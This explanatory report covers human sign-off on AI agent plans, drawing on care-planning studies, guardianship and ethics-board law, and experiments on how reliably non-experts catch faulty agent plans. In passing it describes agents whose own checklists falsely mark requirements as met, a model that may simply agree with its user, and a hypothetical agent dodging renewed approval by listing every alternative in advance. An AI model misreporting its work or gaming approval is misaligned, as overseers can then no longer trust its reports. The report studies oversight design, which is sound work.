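*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* used storyboards, which are short illustrated stories, to test reactions to possible AI agents. The 34 participants lived in the United States, and most had low incomes. They were in two groups: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and nine pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family carer. In sessions of about an hour, researchers showed them scenes about money, driving, cooking, health, safety and social life. The two groups saw the same stories,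 except that the characters were healthy in one version and had memory problems in the other. In one scene, an agent locks the front door when a man with memory problems tries to leave, then messages his wife.

Healthy participants wanted to control the agent and keep it in the background, while those with memory problems wanted it to take a more active role and speak up for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman thought her legal documents should include the agent, as a will includes instructions, so that it could help carry out her wishes. Carers generally wanted to make the final decision because they felt responsible for what happened, although one husband thought a sufficiently intelligent agent should take part in decisions.

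These wishes conflict when Ruth and her daughter disagree. An agent that speaks for Ruth has to tell her daughter things the daughter may not want to hear, but if the daughter controls the agent, she can tell it to stop. Participants with memory problems also worried that an agent would report their bad driving to their children.

Participants in the study talked about imagined agents and did not use real ones. Each carer took part in the same session as the person they cared for, which may have made both more tactful. Participants also chose their own groups based on how they saw their health. Seven of the 16 adults in the "healthy" group reported memory problems on a questionnaire, as did five of the nine carers. Designers of a system that sends plans to a spouse for approval therefore cannot assume that the spouse has no memory problems.

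### Training an agent to speak for you

Sim and colleagues had people try ACPAgent, a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model for advance care planning, in which people discuss and record their wishes for future medical care. They ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 adults aged 41 to 68, six of whom could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Each participant told ACPAgent which activities they valued, what they wanted from medical care and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life.

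They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. For each one, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding, and could then correct it and change their stated preferences before the next scenario.

Participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but only 56 (74.7%) matched the participant's own first choice. In the other 19 cases the agent recommended the opposite, and participants accepted nine of those recommendations. The acceptance rate therefore overstates how well the agent predicted their choices.

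Those nine cases may show people reconsidering after reading good reasons, or they may show people giving in. Kenny Choo, who led the work, warned in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating 86.7% as a measure of success, because agreement can come from deference to a machine or from a model that tends to agree with its user. One participant said that the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Choo worries that a person who adopts the agent's words may also adopt its position.

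The same problem affects plan approval. If Ruth's daughter reads the agent's case for the new company before forming her own view, her approval is weaker evidence that she would have chosen that company. ACPAgent partly avoided this problem by asking for the participant's decision first. Without that step, the nine reversals would have gone undetected.

Sim and colleagues sorted participants' ideas into four roles. The agent could help people work out their wishes, teach them about such decisions, act as a legal proxy, or act as a proxy whose decisions need human sign-off. Some who favoured sign-off wanted a doctor or relative to take final responsibility. One trusted the agent because she had trained it but still wanted another person to witness the process. Sim and colleagues prefer an advocate that presents a person's wishes without displacing human judgment. They also recognise that in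 an ageing society, there may be no one to give sign-off.

The workshops used simplified scenarios in single sessions, and every participant had decision-making capacity. Nobody has yet shown that an agent trained this way would represent a person well years later, after an illness had changed what they wanted.

### Why approval by an AI system is not human sign-off

Before a plan reaches an approver, a second AI system can check that the total is within budget, flag a contract's minimum term, or refuse an action outright. Auto mode in Claude Code already uses a second model to screen actions. But when such a system lets a plan through, no human has made a decision about that plan. Somebody decided earlier to let the system pass plans of that kind, so the arrangement is a standing approval. The log should name that person, not the software, as the approver and record the limits they set.

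Software cannot answer to a court, repay money or lose a licence. Under the Mental Capacity Act it cannot be an attorney, because an attorney must be an adult or, for property and finances only, a trust corporation. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same wrong record. If Sam's agent and its checker both classify the default tax code as harmless, Sam still does not know whether it is.

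Some people would still accept an AI decision. One ACPAgent participant preferred the agent to relatives who would want her to live at any cost, and to a doctor who she believed would have to attempt CPR. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to let a well-performing prediction algorithm decide when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. Better predictions would strengthen the case for changing the law, but they would not settle who is responsible for a bad decision.

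### When nobody is available

The American Geriatrics Society calls older adults "unrepresented" if they lack capacity and have no surrogate or relevant advance directive. Estimates of their number in the United States range from 70,000 to 330,000, according to I.M. Matters. Many more people would become unrepresented if they lost capacity, because they have neither a directive nor anyone to speak for them. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* reports that about 70% of hospitals in a national survey admit people without family each year.

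When people can't make their own medical decisions and have no one to represent them, the staff caring for them may decide. Kim, Perkins and colleagues (2020), in *Nursing Home Staff’s Perceptions of Healthcare Decision Making for Unbefriended Residents*, surveyed 66 staff at three homes in Georgia. Eleven had taken part in decisions for such residents, most often about do-not-resuscitate orders, and the resident's doctor or the home's care team usually decided. By contrast, a hospital nurse quoted in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions* described a default of doing everything to keep the patient alive until staff find someone involved with them.

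The geriatric specialists interviewed by I.M. Matters want the law to recognise close friends, clergy and others who know the person's values, but they advise caution about people who turn up late. One specialist had seen someone use an essentially false identity to try to gain control of a patient's decisions and property. An agent that searched Ruth's contacts for a new approver whenever her daughter failed to answer would make that fraud easier.

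The fallback should therefore be arranged in advance. Ruth could have named a replacement attorney. If her daughter is in hospital, the agent can still pay the gas bill the daughter has already approved, but it should not treat her silence as consent to the care contract. Leaving the two weekly care visits unbooked may be unsafe, so the agent also needs a human contact, such as the local council's social care team, for urgent problems.

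Choo argues that for a growing number of people the alternative to an AI proxy is "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". This is a good reason to let an agent keep a record of someone's wishes and present it to the stranger, who can then make a better decision if a court or statute has given them the authority.

### The objection from disability rights

Requiring another person's approval can take away control that the principal would otherwise have. Suppose Ruth wants to give £60 to the neighbour who drives her to choir. Before she had an agent, she could have handed over the cash. If the agent must get her daughter's approval for every payment, her daughter can block the gift by refusing or not replying.

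Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to use it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the Convention interprets this as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. The committee also rejects tests, like the one in the English Act, that let others take over a person's decisions based on how well that person understands and weighs information. On this view, classifying a principal as "incapacitated" is itself objectionable.

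Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the person. The agent could show Ruth the gift, the balance it would leave in her account and a photograph of the neighbour. Someone she trusts could talk it through with her before she decides. The system would record Ruth as the approver and her daughter as a supporter, who can see the payment and raise concerns about it but cannot veto it.

This works less well for the care contract on a day when Ruth cannot understand what it commits her to, even with help. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would replace best interests with the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, which another human still has to make. Support can also become control, since a supporter who chooses which options Ruth sees may influence her more than one who can openly veto her choices. Article 12 therefore calls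 for safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest.

Not all governments accept the committee's reading. Australia declared when it ratified the Convention that it understood the text to allow substituted decisions as a last resort, and English law still permits them. The objection to substituted decisions is strongest against a system that sends everything to a relative by default. Small, affordable choices that Ruth can understand should stay with her.

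### What the law requires of a human overseer

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires an attorney to stay within the powers granted, put the principal's interests first and take reasonable care. Attorneys who charge for the work must show more skill. Attorneys may use help with routine tasks but generally cannot hand over their discretion. Ruth's daughter can therefore let software pay a bill that she has approved, but she cannot let it choose a care company. These duties come with her role, so they apply even if the software is an ordinary consumer product. American law reaches a similar result through different reasoning, as the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

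Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, to design those systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively. A second AI system does not meet that requirement. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Article 26 requires deployers, the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as quoted in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

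Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. Providers must build or specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out those that providers specify. They also doubt that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time or reverse everything it does.

These duties do not apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give a start date of August 2026, but an amendment adopted later that June moved it to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

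Even then, Article 26 will not apply to most families. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a daughter in Dublin who runs an agent for her mother would have no duties under it. (Ruth's daughter, in England, is outside the Act anyway.) A care company or a professional attorney using the same agent could be a deployer, but would have these oversight duties only if the system counted as high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues classify a tool that schedules medical appointments as minimal risk.

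Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The company that sold the agent to the daughter in Dublin might then have to build in a stop button and explain the system's limits, but nobody would have to check that she knew when to use the button.

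## How guardianship law and research ethics handle changes to an approved plan

Guardians and researchers in the United States already work under rules like those proposed for agents. In several states, a guardian who makes decisions for an adult must give a court a plan for that adult's care. Researchers who study people must submit their plans to an ethics board. Both sets of rules cover changes to the plan, but they differ on which changes they apply to and on whether the guardian or researcher must wait for an answer.

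### Maine: file, then wait thirty days

A guardian in these states mainly decides about an adult's care and living arrangements, while a conservator manages property. The Maine Legislature's *Guardian's plan*, section 5-316 of the state's probate code, sets out this procedure:

1. Whoever asks a court to appoint a guardian files a plan with the request. The judge can therefore read the plan before giving anyone power over the adult.
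2. The plan covers the adult's home, services, medical conditions, need for supervision, activities and relationships. It sets goals, including any goal of restoring the adult's rights, and states how often the guardian will visit and what each service will cost. If the adult already had a plan, the guardian must disclose whether the new one is consistent with it.
3. A guardian who "seeks to deviate significantly" from the plan files a revised one. A change in circumstances also requires a revised plan.
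4. Within 14 days of filing, the guardian sends copies to the adult, to others with a right to notice and to anyone else the court chooses. Recipients have 14 days to object.
5. The court reviews the revised plan, taking account of objections and of the guardian's duties and powers. It may hold a hearing, but it cannot approve the plan until 30 days after filing.
6. After those 30 days, the guardian may carry out the revised plan unless the court orders otherwise.

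Because of the last step, the guardian may go ahead with a significant deviation without sign-off if the court does nothing. The court must review the revised plan, but the section sets no deadline for a decision. Objections can also arrive too late. If the guardian mails the notice on day 14 and it takes three days to arrive, a relative has until day 31 to object, but the guardian may act on day 30.

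The section does not define "significantly". Suppose Ruth lived in Maine and her daughter were her guardian. Hiring a second care company for two mornings a week might count as a small change of supplier. A twelve-week contract that brings strangers into the house looks more significant, but careful guardians could disagree. If Ruth's daughter filed a revised plan, she would have to wait 30 days, and the four weeks of visits she was trying to arrange would be over by then.

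The requirement to file after a change in circumstances covers a problem that a rule about deviations would miss. If Ruth goes into hospital and the agent keeps booking her morning visits, it is following the approved plan exactly, but the plan is now wrong and somebody needs to review it.

### Washington: certain decisions need permission

The Washington State Legislature's *Guardian's plan* gives guardians 90 days after their appointment to file a plan and bars the court from approving it until 30 days after filing. A guardian who files on the last day therefore works for at least 120 days without an approved plan. The plan's contents are similar to Maine's. The adult receives a copy and may object, and the court must then approve the plan or require a new one.

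Washington's section on guardians' plans does not require a guardian who later wants to deviate from the plan to file a revised one, and neither did the original text, reproduced in Justia's *Guardian's plan* (2019). Instead, under the Washington State Legislature's *Combined Chapter 11.130 RCW* (2023), guardians explain in their regular reports whether, how and why they have deviated. The court can set the interval between reports at one, two or three years, so it may not learn of a deviation until long afterwards.

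For some serious decisions, the chapter does not leave the guardian to judge what is significant:

| Decision | What the guardian needs |
|---|---|
| Move the adult permanently to a care setting that restricts leaving or visitors | A provision in the plan, court authorisation, or 14 days' notice with no objection |
| Sell the adult's home or give up its lease | A specific provision in the plan, a specific court order, or 14 days' notice with no objection |
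| Move the adult out of the state | Consistency with the plan and a specific court order |
| Consent to convulsive therapy or psychosurgery | Court authorisation within the previous 30 days, after a hearing |
| Make any other change of home | Notice to the court, the adult and others within 30 days afterwards |

A list like this is easier to follow than the word "significantly", and software could check most of it. But it covers only the decisions that legislators thought of, and Ruth's care contract is not one of them. The list also gives guardians a reason to write broad plans, because a guardian who includes a possible nursing home move in the original plan does not have to give notice before making it. An agent that listed every care company in the county as a "foreseen alternative" would avoid renewed approval in the same way.

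### Approval before the change, or notice afterwards

Maine and Washington drew on a model law approved in 2017 by the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts legislation for states to adopt. A bill in the Hawaii House of Representatives follows that model. It requires a guardian to file a plan within 60 days of appointment and to file again when seeking to deviate significantly from it. The court must approve each filing or require a new plan. A summary from the Montana Legislature also describes courts approving updates to the plan.

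The word "seeks" suggests that the guardian files before making the change, but the plan section of the bill does not expressly require the guardian to wait for an answer. Maine added a rule on when the guardian may proceed. The Hawaii bill also requires guardians to explain any deviation in an annual report. The court therefore learns of small changes after they are made, while significant ones require a new plan.

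Mississippi's version gives the court much less control. According to the text on FindLaw, a guardian needs a plan only if the court asks for one, and has up to 90 days after deciding to deviate from it to file a revision. A guardian could therefore act on the change almost three months before telling the court. The section refers to the court's approval of plans but omits the model law's instruction that the court review them. A separate section, reproduced in LegalFix's *Guardian's well-being report; monitoring of guardianship* (2019), requires a report on a significant deviation within 90 days of a court order, but a court that doesn't know about the deviation has no reason to order a report.

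Mississippi keeps stricter rules for the most serious decisions. Better Chancery's *GAP Act* (2019), a legal practitioner's summary, lists limits on nursing home moves and home sales that closely match Washington's.

| Law | First plan due | What a significant deviation requires | May the guardian act before the court decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model law, as in the Hawaii bill | 60 days after appointment | A new filing when the guardian "seeks" to deviate | Not stated |
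| Maine | With the request for appointment | A revised plan | Yes, 30 days after filing, unless the court orders otherwise |
| Washington | 90 days after appointment | An explanation in the next regular report | Yes, except for listed decisions |
| Mississippi | 90 days after appointment or a court order, if the court requires a plan | A revised plan up to 90 days after the decision | Yes, except for listed decisions |

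### What courts miss

A guardian's report is the guardian's own account. Washington courts must review every report and may send a visitor to interview the adult or the guardian, but they don't have to. Once a court approves a report, the law presumes that anything adequately disclosed in it is accurate unless someone proves otherwise. A deviation from the plan that the guardian leaves out may therefore go unnoticed unless the adult, a relative or a visitor tells the court.

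In *Guardianships* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of those cases, courts had failed to oversee guardians after appointing them. The office chose these cases because abuse had occurred, so they do not show how common such failures are.

A 2020 survey by the National Center for State Courts found that monitoring had since improved, especially in the use of technology, but that courts still had critical needs in staffing and data collection. Disability Rights Washington, the state's official disability advocacy agency, receives frequent complaints about guardians who disregard people's preferences or ignore requests for information. These complaints come from people with a grievance, so they cannot show how most guardians behave, but they suggest that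 a right to object may be of little use to someone who cannot obtain the plan.

None of this evidence measures how many revised plans judges read closely, or how many deviations never reach a court. For agents, an approver could detect at least some unreported deviations by comparing the plan with an independent log of the agent's actions, like the one Hossain and colleagues built.

### Changing an approved study

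Before a US study on people begins, an institutional review board usually has to approve its protocol, the researchers' written plan. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may answer questions but may not otherwise take part in the review. Boards can also consult outside experts, who do not vote.

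Research boards offer a better model for Sam than guardianship does. Most study participants have full capacity but could not tell whether a drug trial's dosing schedule is safe. The board reviews the protocol on their behalf, and the researchers normally still have to ask each participant for consent. Similarly, Sam could have an accountant check the plan for his records and then decide himself.

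Under the federal rule, researchers must promptly report any proposed change, however small, and keep to the approved terms until the board has reviewed and approved it. An expedited procedure lets the chair or an experienced member approve a minor change without a full meeting. Otherwise, a majority of the board must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain a similar rule on changes.

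The rule is looser for medical device studies that have no federal funding and take place at institutions that have not agreed to follow the federal rules. Researchers on these studies need prior approval only for planned deviations that may harm participants' rights, safety or welfare, according to *Planned Deviations* by WCG, which runs a commercial review board. Even under the stricter rule, researchers are often unsure what to submit. Two of the questions they ask WCG most often are whether a change needs board review at all and whether a short administrative letter can replace a full amendment.

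*New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that 76% of clinical trial protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in 2015, and that the average was 3.3 per protocol. An average of 260 days passed between identifying the need for a change and the last approval. Much of that time may have nothing to do with an ethics board, because a company must first draft the change and may then need approval from regulators and several boards.

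Boards must have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to verify that no material changes have occurred. An approver could likewise check some of an agent's tasks against the bank's records or the care agency's bookings, even if the agent has reported no deviation.

Prior approval also cannot deal with every departure from a protocol. A recommendation published by HHS, the US health department, distinguishes deviations that researchers choose, those they foresee but cannot prevent, and those they discover afterwards. An agent can ask before hiring another care company. If the bank announces that its payment service will be down on the day a bill is due, the agent can only warn Ruth's daughter that the payment will be late. If the agent discovers that it has paid the gas bill twice, it is too late to ask permission, so it should report the mistake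 and ask how to correct it.

### The immediate-hazard exception

Researchers may change a study without prior approval when the change is necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. Because the hazard only has to be "apparent", a doctor who sees signs of a dangerous reaction can stop the drug without waiting for proof. The exception is otherwise narrow. For example, it does not cover a delay that would ruin the study's schedule, because the hazard must be to a participant.

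The board examines the change afterwards. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) requires the lead investigator to report the change promptly and the board then to decide whether the modified study is consistent with participants' continued welfare. Under the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects*, researchers must explain why the change could not wait. If the board decides the change was unnecessary, it may treat it as a breach of the regulations and take further action.

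Washington's guardianship law sets tighter deadlines for emergencies. A court can appoint an emergency guardian without first telling the adult if waiting for a hearing would cause substantial harm, but it must notify the adult and the adult's lawyer within 48 hours and hold a hearing within five days. The guardian receives only the powers needed for the emergency, for up to 60 days, and the court can extend them once for up to 60 more.

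An agent could have a similar exception limited to preventing immediate harm. If Sam's new accounting software started sending duplicate payments to suppliers, his agent could disconnect it from the bank and tell him at once. The 240 rejected purchases pose no immediate danger, so the agent can wait for an answer before giving them the default tax code.

Ruth's case is harder. If a carer fails to arrive on a morning when she needs help taking her medicine, somebody has to act. The agent could call her daughter or the council's social care team. It could not use the exception to hire the new company, because a contract for 24 visits goes far beyond what one missed visit requires.

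### What agents can copy, and what they cannot

Guardianship law requires notice to more than one person. When Ruth's daughter receives a revised plan, the agent could also send a readable version to Ruth and, if Ruth had agreed to it, to her brother. Either might know that Ruth dislikes the proposed company. The brother's copy should leave out Ruth's bank balance and anything else he doesn't need in order to comment. Ruth should receive a copy even if her daughter has the authority to decide, because Ruth may be able to object to a stranger in her house even on a day when she cannot assess the contract.

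Both systems also separate changes that need a new decision from changes that need less scrutiny. Maine relies on the word "significantly" to make the distinction, Washington lists particular decisions, and the research rules let one experienced reviewer handle minor amendments. Choosing a test of materiality for agents is a separate problem, but these examples show the drawback of each approach. A general word leaves people unsure which changes qualify, a list misses some changes, and a rule that covers every change needs a quick way to approve small ones.

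Guardianship timetables do not suit AI agents. Maine's waiting period gives relatives time to open a letter, ask questions and object, whereas an agent can discover that two mornings are missing and book replacements within minutes. Cutting the wait from thirty days to thirty minutes would keep the procedure in form, but the daughter might be driving and Ruth might be asleep. Maine's rule that the guardian may proceed if the court does not respond would then be dangerous, because the lack of a response would usually mean that nobody had seen the request.

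Pausing only the affected part of the work would shorten the delay. In correspondence about cancer trials, HHS explained that when new information about risks requires changes to the consent documents, researchers cannot enrol new participants until a board has approved the revision. This does not by itself end treatment for people already in the trial. Ruth's agent could likewise pay the approved bills and book the one morning still available while it waits for an answer about the other two. Sam's agent could keep testing the records that the new software accepts.

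A court can remove a guardian who fails in their duties, and a board can act against a researcher who changes a study without good reason. The possibility of these penalties gives both a reason to report deviations honestly. An AI agent faces no such penalties, so its reports need checking against records it cannot alter.

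## How well reviewers without expertise detect a bad plan

Judges and ethics boards review plans as part of their work, but Sam has never moved a set of accounts before, and Ruth's daughter may never have read a care company's contract. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 online workers judged an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of the six plans contained a fault, and most participants trusted each of those three.

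### The plan-then-execute experiment

He and colleagues took the tasks from a set of test problems for agents. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote each plan as a numbered list, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated bank, airline or repair service. A tutorial explained to participants how this worked.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 to 64 people in each group. Two groups could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the other two had to use it as written. During execution, one group in each pair saw every action before it ran and could approve it, send it back with comments or choose a different one. The other group had to accept whatever the agent did.

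After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues call trust "calibrated" when a person trusts a good plan or distrusts a faulty one. Let b be the share of plans that are faulty, d the detection rate, and w the share of good plans that people wrongly distrust. Average calibrated trust is then:

C = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − w)

Half of the original plans were faulty, so someone who trusted all of them would score 50%. All four groups averaged 50% or 51%. The chance to edit did not significantly improve calibrated trust on any task and reduced it on the alarm task.

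The table shows how many people in the two groups that could not edit the plans distrusted each one, and how He and colleagues rated each plan's quality on a five-point scale. Ratings are given as a range where the two editing groups differed.

| Task | Fault in the original plan | Distrusted the plan | Quality as written | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | One step contains both trades, so the agent makes only the first | 11% and 20% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
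| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 21% and 11% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | A last step that matches none of the agent's tools | 10% and 3% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Change a weekday alarm | None | 6% and 3% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book return flights | None | 13% and 16% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% and 19% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

If distrust counts as detection, these figures mean that participants detected about 13% of the faulty plans, after weighting for group size. They also distrusted about 13% of the good plans. Rejecting good and bad plans at the same rate offers no more protection than rejecting plans at random. The comparison is imperfect because the good and faulty plans belonged to different tasks. But people in a pilot study had rated the tasks with faulty plans as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious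 of those plans.

Some of the faults mattered little. When participants could neither edit the plan nor intervene, the agent still completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time. Participants who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, but their answers were scored as wrong. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan never worked unless someone edited it. Only about 16% of the participants who couldn't edit that plan distrusted it.

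To spot the error in the currency plan, participants had to remember that each main step produces one action and notice that the second step contained two trades. The plan otherwise looked right, as it listed both trades with the correct amounts. He and colleagues suspect that this kind of plausibility misled people. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Experience with language models had almost no correlation with calibrated trust in the plans (0.05).

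### Spoiled plans and late corrections

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Splitting the second step was the correct fix for the currency plan, and the success rate on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13% in the editing groups.

Editing made good plans worse. On the alarm task, the agent produced the correct result for 89% to 95% of people who left the plan alone, but for 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

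A reviewer can therefore do harm by approving a bad plan or by spoiling a good one. Some edits are safer than others. If Ruth's daughter lowers a spending limit on her approval form, the worst likely result is a late bill and another question from the agent. If she deletes a step because it looks redundant, a later step may fail without it. The agent should recheck an edited plan and tell her what her change will affect.

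Intervening during execution helped significantly on one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but when carrying it out the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who could not intervene, 3% to 6% got the right trip, compared with 22% or 23% of those who could. Participants could compare the itinerary with the places and dates in the request, yet more than three-quarters ended up with the wrong trip even when they could intervene. Some users in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) overlooked an agent's first mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

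The experiment by He and colleagues had several limits. All participants were between 18 and 50, spoke proficient English and had a good record on Prolific, a research recruitment website. The study did not include people with dementia or relatives deciding for someone else. Participants did not risk their own money, although they earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that does not show whether people would notice the rest.

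Participants also never had a simple choice between approving and refusing a plan. Those who distrusted a plan but could not edit it had to continue anyway. A person who knows that refusing will stop a payment may read more carefully than someone answering a question about trust.

### Checking against a clear standard

People do better when they can test each step against known rules. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The task has fixed rules and a stated goal, so a patient reader can check every move. Half of the plans from GPT-4o, a language model, were wrong, and participants judged 76% of its plans correctly.

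That figure rose to 88% when participants first read an explanation. However, the researchers had prepared the explanations, and each one correctly stated whether the plan worked. If the plan failed, the explanation gave the reason, such as a ball left in the wrong room. The improvement shows that people can use a reliable verdict. An agent's own explanation may repeat the mistake in its plan, and Chen and colleagues did not test that case. The researchers' explanations made little difference to how much people said they trusted the planner.

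In another version, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onward. They judged 69% of these plans correctly. Neither the drop from the original 76% nor the slight rise in average trust after the rewrite was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has fixed its own errors. If Sam asks his agent to recheck the tax codes, he should not take a second version of the same proposal as confirmation.

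People also miss errors when the work is finished and the evidence is in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using the Magentic-UI prototype, each with 12 technology company employees. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

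The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

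In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's full record plus the checklist with the record alone. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The gain came from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the record. With the checklist, people caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgement, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met.

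These results can be set beside those of He and colleagues and the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues:

| What people judged | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly rejected | What they could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for everyday tasks, without editing | About 13% | About 13% | The request and the tutorial's rules |
| Finished answers from a web agent | 54% | 0% to 8% | The agent's record and the open web |
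| Requests for permission to act | 45% to 76% | 8% to 14% | From a short description up to the user's instruction and the file's history |

The experiments used different people, tasks and faults, so the table is not proof of why the rates differ. Still, the rate was lowest for plans whose faults depended on how the agent worked internally, and highest when the screen showed the user's own instruction beside the evidence.

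### What Sam could catch in his accounts

Some errors in the move to new software would conflict with things Sam remembers or can look up, and others would not.

| Error | Could Sam catch it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The export leaves out a supplier | Yes, because he knows whom he buys from | A list of suppliers with the last order from each |
| A supplier he has paid still appears as unpaid | Probably | The amount owed beside the latest bank payment |
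| The agent cancels the old program before comparing the records | Probably, if he reads the steps in order | A warning that he may lose access to the old records |
| The software records card sales after deducting the card company's fee | Only with a figure to compare | One day's sales beside that day's till receipt |
| The 240 rejected purchases all receive the default tax code | Not from the plan | The tax due in both systems, and an accountant |
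| A new freezer appears as an everyday expense when tax law treats it as equipment | No | An accountant |

He would recognise the freezer but not know that its category was wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who used a coding agent. The agent's program sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

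### Aids to understanding

A short plan in plain language is the simplest aid. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for Microsoft Excel and tested it with 24 spreadsheet users. The agent asked clarifying questions, then wrote a plan of no more than seven one-sentence steps. Participants preferred this agent to one that started immediately, and they made fewer refinements afterwards. The finished workbooks were about equally good. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a short plan helps people find faults.

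Their agent also had instructions to leave out low-level technical details. This makes a plan easier to read, but it could hide Sam's most serious problem inside the step "import the records". His summary should keep any detail that could cost him money, even a technical one such as the effect of the default code on his tax return. Sam would then know to ask about it.

Knowing what results to expect can help a reviewer who does not understand the method. Kumar and colleagues let users run part of a plan and look at the workbook before continuing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends something similar: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. After a trial import of one month's records, Sam's agent could show him the new figures beside the old ones.

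Comparing the tax due in each program might reveal a wrong tax code, which comparing sales totals cannot do. If the old program shows £3,100 for a quarter and the new one shows £2,650, Sam can see that something is wrong without understanding tax. The comparison makes the defect visible, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were much better at noticing visible failures than silent defects. The figures should come directly from the two programs, because a tick supplied by the agent could give Sam the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. If the old books were wrong too, the figures could match and Sam could miss the error.

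Asking approvers to restate a plan in their own words might make them read it more closely. None of these experiments tested restatement, but Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested related exercises with 214 people. A cognitive forcing function is a task meant to make people think before they can continue. Participants reviewed plans and finished drafts for writing tasks, three of which had a fault in the plan. One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

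Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on faulty output the most, without making the work feel harder, but participants considered the what-if questions more helpful. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage and may have been worse. A designer who chose between these aids based on user preference could therefore pick the less effective one.

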